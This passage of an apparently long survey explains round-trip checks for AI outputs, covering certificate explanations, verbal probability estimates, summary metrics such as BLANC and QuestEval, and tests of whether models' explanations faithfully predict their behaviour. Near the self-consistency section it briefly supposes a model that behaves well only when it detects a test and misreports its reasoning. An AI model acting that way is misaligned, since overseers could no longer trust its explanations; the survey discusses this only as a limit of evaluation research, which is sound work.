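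Errors are more likely to cancel when a theorem is well known. For example, every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If the formal version has "greater than 0" instead, it is false, because 1 has no prime factors. A decoder that has memorised the theorem may still write "greater than 1", and the faulty statement will then pass the round-trip test.

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, start from the formal side. A certificate is a record that verification software produces to show that a process obeys or breaks a rule. One kind lists a path through the stages of a bank's procedures, with names such as SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck. A small neural network explains the certificate in English, a second network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation, and an ordinary program compares the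 two. It calculates two scores:

Soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C′*)|

Completeness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C*)|

*F*(*C*) is the set of facts in the original certificate, and *F*(*C′*) is the set in the rebuilt one. If the original contains facts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the rebuilt one contains 1, 2 and 5, soundness is 2/3 and completeness is 1/2. An explanation passes if soundness is 1, meaning every fact in the rebuilt certificate is also in the original.

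Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this penalises invented content by construction. If the first network mentions a stage that is not in the certificate, the second will include it in the reconstruction, and the comparison will expose it. This is the literal-decoder argument again, and it fails if the first network consistently swaps two names, such as SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck, and the second learns to undo the swap. This is unlikely because the first network also trains on reference explanations and can copy names directly from the certificate. Both features tie the words to their usual meanings, which the cycle alone would not do. The comparison would also miss an added claim that the bank has met its legal duties, because a certificate has no place for such a claim.

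When the researchers swapped two stage names in each of 420 explanations, the number that passed fell from 259 to 72. Some of those 72 may still have been true, because certain certificates contain unordered sets, where a swap changes nothing. The rest were false explanations that passed. The second network is therefore highly sensitive to the names, but the result doesn't show that it will catch every invention.

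Their main result is that 90.0% of explanations passed. They call this a lower bound on the share that are faithful, because the second network also failed on 3.6% of the reference explanations. It would be a lower bound only if no unfaithful explanation passed. The figure also depends on selection. With a single configuration, 61.7% passed. To reach 90.0%, the system tried 37 configurations on the harder kinds of certificate and kept the explanation whose reconstruction covered the most of the original. This selection favours faithful explanations, but it also favours any from which the second network happens to reconstruct more than the explanation states.

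Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 assigned a stage to the wrong part of the certificate, 14 left stages out and 8 misdescribed its structure. An explanation that leaves out a stage can fail without inventing anything. If a path runs from A to B to C and the explanation mentions only A and C, the second network may rebuild a direct step from A to C, which counts as a wrong fact.

Rodriguez and colleagues had four large language models explain certificates and rebuild them from the explanations, in all 16 pairings. When one model did both tasks, 73.7% of explanations passed on average, compared with 69.7% for mixed pairs. The researchers suggest that each model has its own conventions for explaining, which others don't always follow. A tester who uses the same model for both tasks will therefore tend to overestimate how well other readers can use the explanation.

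### Probabilities in words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran a round trip simple enough to analyse completely. They gave a language model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability. In a separate request, they gave the model that phrase and asked for a number. They measured the error as the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials for each of 19 models.

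Part of this error is unavoidable. A model that only ever answers 25, 50, 75 or 95 will turn 43 into 50, however consistent it is. To find the smallest possible average error for a model with *k* different answers, divide the scale into *k* equal stretches, each 100/*k* wide, and let the model return the midpoint of the right one. The original number is never more than half a stretch from the midpoint, and on average it is a quarter of a stretch away:

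Error floor = (100 / *k*) / 4 = 25 / *k*

With four answers, the lowest possible average error is 6.25. A model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50 has an average error of 25, so an error above 25 is worse than having no information.

| Model | Different answers (*k*) | Floor | Average error | Excess over floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 |
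| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 19.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 24.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 23.89 |

GPT-5.5 had the smallest error of all 19 models, but GPT-5.4 used its smaller range of answers more consistently. A low floor isn't always a good sign, because a model that answers erratically will also produce many different numbers. Erratic answers may explain why Gemma 4 8B has such a high *k*.

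The researchers repeated each number five times, which helps show which step caused an error. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases about as consistently as most other models, so its errors came mainly from turning them back into numbers. In a separate test it sometimes reversed the scale, and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, yet still did better than always answering 50. Petridis and colleagues conclude that the way it converts phrases back into numbers compensates for its inconsistent wording. Varied wording is not necessarily an error, though, since "unlikely" and "improbable" can both lead back to the right number.

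A model can also be perfectly consistent with itself and still mislead people. On average, the 19 models took "possible" to mean about 51%, while people in earlier studies put it at about 37%. A model that writes "possible" for 51% and reads it back as 51% has a round-trip error of 0, but a typical human reader would be off by about 14 points.

### Choosing among solutions

Kim and Yoon's *CCQA* uses regenerated questions to choose among five solutions only when no answer has a majority. That happened on 36% of the grade-school mathematics problems, averaged over eight small models. On those problems, the most common answer was right 19.2% of the time, and the solution whose regenerated question best matched the original was right 22.1% of the time.

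The gain was larger on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 36.9% to 48.0%, but only 6% of those questions lacked a majority answer. With five solutions per question, either yes or no must have a majority unless some solutions gave neither. Part of the gain may therefore have come from rejecting solutions that failed to answer yes or no.

The method depends heavily on its decoder. Two small general-purpose models could not write usable questions from solutions, and one produced remarks about subtraction instead. Kim and Yoon therefore trained a separate model to write the questions.

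Even a good decoder will miss some errors, because solutions tend to repeat the question. In one example, Marco and his father pick 30 pounds of strawberries between them, and the father's weigh 11 pounds. The solution states both figures and subtracts to get 19. If it had given 21 instead, the decoder would probably still have produced the same question from those two figures. The check is better at catching misreadings of the problem than arithmetic errors.

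## Summaries: checking a text that is meant to leave things out

A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so a good one will fail any test that requires full recovery of the source. Testers instead measure coverage, which is how much of the source's content survives in the summary, and factual consistency, which is whether the source supports everything the summary states. They need both measures because an empty summary contains no errors, and a copy of the document with an invented paragraph at the end has full coverage.

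Take a source of three sentences: "The town library opened its doors in 1931. A fire forced it to close in 1974. It did not reopen to the public until 1980." Here are three summaries of it:

- **Omission:** "The library opened in 1931 and reopened in 1980."
- **Addition:** "Paid for by a brewer, the library opened in 1931, closed after a fire in 1974 and reopened in 1980."
- **Substitution:** "The library opened in 1931, closed after a flood in 1974 and reopened in 1980."

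Only the first is entirely true to the source.

### Predicting the document with and without the summary

One way to measure a summary's coverage is to test how much it helps a language model guess words hidden in the document. *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020) does this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The program hides every sixth word of a sentence, skipping words of fewer than four letters. BERT predicts the hidden words twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops as long as the summary. The program then shifts the gaps and repeats the test until it has tested every eligible word.

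BLANC = (*N*<sub>help</sub> − *N*<sub>base</sub>) / *N*<sub>total</sub>

*N*<sub>help</sub> is the number of correct guesses with the summary, *N*<sub>base</sub> the number with the full stops, and *N*<sub>total</sub> the number of hidden words. Suppose the hidden words in the library story are "fire" and the three dates, and BERT can guess none of them without a summary. The omission summary supplies two of the four and scores 0.5. The addition summary supplies all four and scores 1, because the source has no gap where the brewer could cause a wrong guess. Real summaries mostly score between 0 and 0.3.

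Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, revived an older idea. In 1998 Hovy and Lin had asked three people to guess a document letter by letter, one with the document in view, one with a summary and one with nothing. The person with nothing sometimes took more than three hours. Egan and colleagues replaced the people with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the number of guesses with information content:

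*I*(*D*) = −log *p*(*D*)

Information gained = *I*(*D*) − *I*(*D* | *S*)

Shannon Score = [*I*(*D*) − *I*(*D* | *S*)] / [*I*(*D*) − *I*(*D* | *D*)]

*p*(*D*) is the probability the model assigns to document *D*, and *I*(*D* | *S*) is the information content that remains in *D* after the model has read summary *S*. The last line divides the gain from reading the summary by the gain from reading the document itself.

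In the library story, suppose each date is one of 128 equally likely years (7 bits) and the cause of closure is one of eight equally likely causes (3 bits). If the model predicts all the remaining words with certainty, the document contains 24 bits. The omission summary supplies two dates, or 14 bits, for a Shannon Score of 0.58. The addition summary supplies all 24 bits and scores 1.

Real scores are much lower. For a news report about a whale's record migration, the information content was 580 with no summary, 482 after an accurate one-sentence summary and 52 after the report itself, so the summary scored 0.19. A nonsensical sentence that called Baja a "Pacific website" lowered the information content to 540 and scored 0.08, probably because it shared words with the report. Even summaries by human editors never scored above 0.4.

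Neither method detects false claims well. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators found 65 factual errors in 300 machine-written summaries, and that the correlation between BLANC scores and the errors was only −0.14. The researchers also swapped names and other details in 1,500 correct summaries from the *Daily Mail* and 1,500 from CNN. BLANC scores fell for 56% of the *Daily Mail* summaries and rose for 32%, while they fell for 50% of the CNN summaries and rose for 37%.

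*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tested BLANC on one-sentence BBC summaries. The score averaged 5.99% for the original summaries and 0.51% for summaries taken from other articles. Inserting up to three wrong names lowered it only to 5.30%, and errors that didn't involve names lowered it only to 5.97%. BLANC therefore mostly measures whether a summary is about the right article. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) uses BLANC to measure informativeness and other models to measure factual consistency.

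### Asking questions of both texts

Another family of methods compares answers instead of words. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, has four steps:

1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A language model writes questions to which these are the answers, and the program keeps the 20 most probable ones.
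3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares and averages the results.

In one of their examples, a summary credits the rugby player Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the match report, which exposes the error. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed a similar method, *FEQA*, which also draws its questions from the summary.

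Such questions can't reveal an omission, because nobody asks about a fact that the summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues note that their score is highest whenever the summary contains some subset of the source's information. To find omissions, the questions have to come from the source. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, use both directions:

Precision = average over questions from *S* of overlap(answer from *D*, answer from *S*)

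Recall = Σ *W*(*q*) · P(*S* answers *q*) / Σ *W*(*q*), over questions *q* from *D*

*W*(*q*) is the importance of question *q*, which a separate model estimates after learning which questions human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall).

The table applies each method to the library summaries. The source yields four equally important questions, one about each of the three dates and one about the cause of the closure. The addition summary yields a fifth, about who paid. For the substitution, the table assumes that a model gives "fire" a probability of 1/64 after reading "flood".

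| Method | Omission | Addition | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLANC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shannon Score | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Questions from the summary (QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval precision) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Questions from the source (QuestEval recall) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QuestEval, combined | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The only entirely true summary comes last in every row except the one for questions drawn from the summary. Combining the two directions doesn't help here, because the omission lowers the combined score more than the invention does. A tester who cares about truth should therefore read the precision score on its own. Durmus and colleagues likewise recommend measuring content selection and faithfulness separately.

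The substitution gets a full recall score in QuestEval because recall measures only whether the summary answers a question, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this so that a summary with "ACL" would not score lower when the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics", and they acknowledge that it also allows wrong answers to count.

Questions from the source can catch substitutions if the program also compares the answers. This explains why Gabriel and colleagues found such questions to be the more robust test of factual consistency across different kinds of text, a result that seems to contradict the table. They made their false summaries by altering true ones, so most errors also removed a fact that those questions covered. The questions would not have caught a purely additional claim, like the one about the brewer.

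### Agreement with human judges

Human ratings confirm that direction matters. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, QuestEval's precision correlated at 0.47 with ratings of consistency and 0.22 with ratings of relevance, which reflect how well a summary selects important content. Its recall correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance.

Early results varied widely with the data. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human judgements of consistency on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but 0.17 on BBC summaries, which reword their sources more. When Scialom and colleagues reimplemented QAGS and ran it on SummEval, which also uses CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, they got 0.20. Against its authors' own ratings, FEQA reached 0.32 on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and 0.26 on BBC summaries. Some of the errors came from the models that answered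 the questions. Durmus and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand and found that the answering model had behaved correctly on 78.

High correlations can also be misleading. When Egan and colleagues ranked whole summarization systems instead of single summaries, the Shannon Score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with consistency, and BLANC had 0.56. But the average length of the passages a system copied from the article had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.65. Systems that copy more make fewer errors, and their summaries also make the article easier to predict, so a coverage score can track consistency without detecting any false claims.

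### Language-model judges and training rewards

Question-based scores are still in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), for example, describes QAGS and QuestEval as part of its evaluation of summaries in low-resource languages. But large language models now do much of the checking by judging a summary directly against its source. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) traces this change and warns against treating the human labels in older test sets as fixed truth.

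Newer test sets contain deliberately added errors. For *LongNovel* (2026), language models rewrote human summaries of novels to include particular types of false claim. Two annotators then compared false versions with true ones, and their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. Testers need such known false texts to measure a check's pass rates.

Other methods split a summary into single claims and verify each one. The result depends on what the checker may consult. If a brewer did pay for the library but the source doesn't mention it, the claim will fail a check against the source alone and pass one that uses outside knowledge. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran four claim-splitting methods with outside knowledge, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than those by models. The paper notes that source-only checks count any outside fact as a hallucination,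 which penalizes human writers who add background.

Reconstruction is now also used to train summarizers. AI agents that work for hours build up long histories, and a short summary takes less compute to reread. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write such summaries. They hide about half of the old history, and a fixed decoder tries to restore it from the summary and the visible text. Another model grades how much of the hidden text the decoder recovered and how much of its output was correct. The summarizer's reward is the sum of these grades, minus a penalty for length. Training worked less well when only a quarter of the history was hidden, because the decoder could rely on the visible text.

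A web-search agent scored 0.48 with the resulting summaries, compared with 0.52 with its full history, at less than a quarter of the cost. It scored 0.41 when the reward came from a model that graded the summary directly, and 0.29 with no training. But a false claim in a summary lowers the reward only if it misleads the decoder, and the reward also falls when the decoder makes things up for reasons unrelated to the summary.

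Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, raise this problem explicitly. They argue that reconstructing the source from the summary fails to penalise false claims that stand next to true ones. Their summarizer reads a scientific paper or a conversation piece by piece and updates a summary of limited length. It receives two rewards besides one for success at the task:

Informativeness = (1/|*Y*|) [ log *q*(*Y* | *z*) − log *q*(*Y* | no summary) ]

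Consistency = (1/|*z*|) [ log *q*(*z* | *H*) − log *q*(*z* | no source) ]

Here *z* is the new summary and *Y* is what the summary should help to predict, such as the answers to questions about the paper. *H* is the previous summary plus the latest piece of text, *q* is the probability from a separately trained model, and the bars denote length in tokens. The consistency reward reverses the round trip by measuring how much the source helps to predict the summary. In the library story, the source makes "1931" far more probable but not "paid for by a brewer", so the invented phrase lowers the average. A false claim that the source makes more probable, such as that firefighters saved the books, could still be rewarded.

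Jeong and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1, a model from a different company than their summarizer, check the final summaries claim by claim. For conversations, where the summary tracks the user's goals and preferences, 4.27% of claims contradicted the record with the consistency reward, compared with 6.48% without it. For scientific papers, the reward did not reduce contradictions, which were 1.06% with it and 0.56% without. It did make the summaries of papers more useful, raising the score on questions about them from 51.5% to 66.4%.

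### Background knowledge

A decoder may fill in what a summary omits, from prior knowledge or by guessing, and the summary then gets credit for information it doesn't contain. GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to "Pacific" and "journey" after processing the accurate summary of the whale report, although the summary included neither word. A good summary can omit what a reader with the same knowledge will infer, but these inferences matter to a tester who wants to know what the text itself preserves.

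The basic control is to subtract the decoder's score without the summary. BLANC does this by putting full stops in place of the summary, much as the tests of code descriptions use a "TODO" comment. A further control is a mismatched summary, because any news prose might help a model predict a news article. Egan and colleagues tried this on 100 articles, and the right summary always scored higher than both a summary of another article and a shuffled version of itself.

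Neither control accounts for background knowledge that the summary prompts the decoder to use. Suppose an article describes the first Moon landing and the summary leaves out the year. A decoder that reads "the first Moon landing" will supply 1969, but with no summary, or one about a bank merger, it could not identify the event. Both baselines will therefore be low, and the test will credit the summary with a date it omits. Giving the decoder only the article's title would be a fairer baseline.

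Another safeguard is to test on documents that the decoder can't have seen in training. Jeong and colleagues used 338 papers published after the model's training data ended. The model that answered questions from the summaries could choose "insufficient information" instead of one of the four answers. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and abstaining scored zero, so random guessing among the four answers would average zero. The answering model abstained on 68% of questions when the summarizer had no special training, and on 32% after the summarizer was trained with MaxIM.

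## Simulatability: predicting a model from its own explanation

When the source is a model's behaviour, the decoder is an observer who reads an explanation and predicts what the model will answer. The simulatability of an explanation is how much it improves those predictions. Summaries get credit for what a decoder could have guessed without them, and explanations can too, so the basic experiment measures the observer's accuracy twice:

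Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

### The basic experiment

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks for human observers. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the second task easier to score by changing the input themselves and having people predict the new output. Researchers still use this version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses it to compare the reasons a model gives with scores that are computed for each part of the input and then put into words.

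Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five algorithms, not from the networks themselves. One of these, LIME, lists the features of an input that mattered most and gives each a weight.

The experiment had four controls. In the forward task, the students predicted outputs only for inputs whose explanations they had not seen, because a LIME explanation displays the network's output. They also made a first round of predictions after studying the same examples without explanations. The researchers balanced the inputs between those the network got right and those it got wrong, so that a student could not succeed by working out the true answer. Finally, the students had to predict every output, so an explanation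 method that helped with only a few cases could not score well because students skipped the rest.

Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 points, from an average of 71%. A method that shows the most similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual task by 9.5 points, from 63%. With so few students, the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the students saw the examples twice. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped on the counterfactual task.

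### Leakage

An explanation in ordinary language can reveal the answer without describing the reasons for it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer only has to match "exhausted" with "exhaustion" to pick the answer.

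Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could name the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. Discarding such explanations would leave very little to test. By this measure, about 85% of human-written explanations for a set of common-sense questions leaked. So did about 97% of those for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers therefore kept the leaking explanations but calculated the gain separately for the two groups:

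*G* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ( 1[*ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>] − 1[*ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>] )

LAS = ½ (*G*<sub>leaking</sub> + *G*<sub>non-leaking</sub>)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an input, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's answer, *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is its explanation and *n* is the number of explanations in the group. The first term in the sum is 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. The second term is defined the same way, except that the observer sees only the input.

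The following invented example has ten explanations, eight of which leak.

| Group | Explanations | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | +0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 7 | +0.10 |

The plain gain is positive, but LAS is (0.25 − 0.50)/2, or −0.125. The explanations helped only when they gave the answer away and were misleading otherwise.

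The same thing happened with real explanations. On the common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of its answers, slightly more than the 90.1% for human-written explanations of human answers. But the model's LAS was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. The best of the four models scored 10.3. These were small models from 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

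A drawback of the adjustment is that both groups count equally, however small one is, so about 3% of the human explanations on SNLI determine half the score. The definition of leakage is also broad enough to include any explanation that gives its reasons so fully that the answer follows from them. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, since most explanations leak, including human-written ones.

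They also collected 902 explanation ratings from online workers. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so people seem to have rewarded explanations for restating it.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen and colleagues, who gave the example of the model that says all birds can fly, limit leakage by having the observer predict answers to related questions. Their procedure has four steps:

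1. A language model reads an explanation and writes several related questions.
2. An observer decides what answer the explanation implies for each question, or that it implies none.
3. The researchers discard the questions for which it implies none.
4. The model that wrote the explanation answers the remaining questions.

Two scores follow:

Precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>*x′*</sub> 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

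Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*

*C* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x′*) is the answer the observer infers for question *x′*, and *o*(*x′*) is the model's actual answer. Suppose the questions are whether penguins, ostriches and sparrows can fly, and whether bats lay eggs. "All birds can fly" implies "yes" to the first three but doesn't answer the fourth, so *C* contains only the first three. If the model says "yes" only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. One way to measure similarity is the share of content words that two questions have in common. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" have one of their three distinct content words in common, so the similarity is 1/3 for every pair and generality is 2/3. A broad explanation can mispredict most of the model's answers to the questions it covers, and in the experiments generality did not correlate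 with precision.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. When the task was to choose which of two replies people would prefer, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Chains of thought, which the models wrote before answering, were no more precise than explanations they wrote afterwards.

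These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because no observer made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original factual questions correctly, so an observer who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer to each related question might have done nearly as well as one who read them.

The researchers included a control with explanations known to be bad. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the other answer. Precision fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2% with the forced ones, so the test can detect an explanation that argues for the wrong conclusion. The control does not cover false accounts of how the model reached the right conclusion, such as Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding, and these are much harder to catch.

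The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012. Noisy ratings do not account for this, because different people's ratings of plausibility correlated with one another at 0.388. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore fail to improve precision.

Human observers sometimes disagreed about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some observers thought it also implied an answer about turtles and sharks, since one could compare their lifespans too, while others thought it did not, because it mentioned neither animal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 for the factual questions and 0.27 for the preference task.

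### Rebuilding an input from the stated reasons

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, removed the separate observer. In their input reconstruction test, a fixed rule turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input, and the original model answers it. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, they should produce it again:

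*r* = *R*(*x*, *e*); if *f*(*r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), the explanation is unfaithful

*R* is the rule, *r* the rebuilt input and *f* the model's prediction.

In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second says they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model correctly judged that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Its explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The rule extracted the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" from this explanation, and the model now judged that the first implied the second. The stated reason therefore could not have decided the original answer, which more likely depended on the detail about the work building.

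The researchers also used ComVE, a task in which the model chooses which of two sentences defies common sense. Here the rule is to replace the sensible sentence with the explanation. A model rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favour of "Giraffes have long necks", and explained that monkeys have short necks. Asked to choose between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected the first.

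The table gives the range across four ways of training a model to explain itself. The last column shows the number of failures divided by the number of inputs that the rule could rebuild.

| Dataset | Inputs rebuilt | Failures, share of all explanations | Failures, share of rebuilt inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 39–45% | 7.7–9.7% | 17–24% |
| ComVE | 100% | 22.7–40.3% | 22.7–40.3% |

The paper's text gives a rate of up to 14% for SNLI, which does not match its table. Much of the apparent gap between the two datasets arises because the rule could not rebuild most SNLI inputs.

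Atanasova and colleagues caution that a model could pass every test and still write unfaithful explanations. Their rules are specific to each task. The SNLI rule works because most explanations in that dataset follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", and they could not write any rule for a third dataset of common-sense questions. A model may also change its answer because a bare pair like "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" is unlike the longer sentences in the original problem.

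### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism of such tests, that they measure agreement between outputs, can be set out as an argument:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer.
2. The tests observe only what a model writes in response to original and altered inputs.
3. Different internal processes can write the same things.
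4. Passing the tests therefore shows that a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and leaves open whether its explanations describe the process.

Parcalabescu and Frank add evidence that the tests do not measure one common property. They ran several, including the reconstruction test, on the same 11 models, with 100 examples per task. Another of the tests, also by Atanasova and colleagues, inserts a word into the input, such as "blue" into "a tall person in a suit". If the model's answer changes, its explanation must mention the new word to pass. On ComVE, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 passed the insertion test 86% of the time and the reconstruction test 19% of the time. For a Falcon model of the same size, the rates were 22% and 95%.

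GPT-2 passed the reconstruction test every time, although it chose between the two sentences no better than chance. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute such extreme scores to the model's insensitivity to changes in the input. A model that gives the same answer to everything will always pass a test that it can fail only by changing its answer. A more charitable explanation for the disagreement between the tests is that each detects a different kind of unfaithfulness.

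Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They still class it as a measure of consistency. Premise 3 also applies to it, because two processes can depend on the same words but use them differently.

Mayne and colleagues reply from a different view of faithfulness. They hold that a faithful explanation should help people anticipate the model's behaviour on similar inputs, which is the main thing people want explanations for. A doctor using a diagnostic model needs to know how it will judge the next patient. If two processes gave the same answer to every possible input, the difference between them would never affect a patient.

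The reply is persuasive as long as the tested inputs resemble the ones that matter later. The school method, for example, predicts Claude's sums until Claude makes an error. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could give explanations that predict its behaviour perfectly in the laboratory but not outside it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that the results may not apply to models that do. The objection therefore matters most to people who use explanations to look for deception, and much less to those who want to know how a model will handle more cases of a familiar kind.

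### Whether recent models' explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released by early 2026. They drew 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except for the dilemmas, the pairs came from existing records and differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the incoherent patient descriptions that automatic editing can produce. The observers were five language models, some of them among the 18 tested. They saw the answer to the first case with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeated the answer would not help them.

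The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the models' normalized gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. By dataset, the normalized gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%.

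A perfect score was unattainable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

The most informative control replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If an explanation helps only because it is a sensible argument for the answer, the replacement should help just as much.

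| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The models' own explanations did better than the replacements in all five families, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements produced about nine tenths of the gain, even though their writers had no access to the workings of the model being predicted. Most of the improvement therefore reflects reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. The difference between the columns is better evidence of faithfulness than the gain itself.

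Some explanations misled the observers. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In the income task, this happened more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features, rather than that they are hiding social bias.

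Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people as well as language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues report that the results were also positive.

### Training models to write predictive explanations

Because the gain is a number, developers can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so with models including gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. One version of their training uses planted hints, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A:

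1. The model answers a question with the hint and without it.
2. An observer model reads the question with the hint, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state openly that the hint influenced it. It makes up to ten attempts, until the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

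The other version replaces hints with general changes to the question, such as swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. The researchers kept only changed questions that the observer would have answered differently from the model, so that the observer had to rely on the model's reasoning.

Their abstract reports a gain of 35 points with hints and 2 points on general questions. It describes the first figure as accuracy, but the experiments with hints use a different score:

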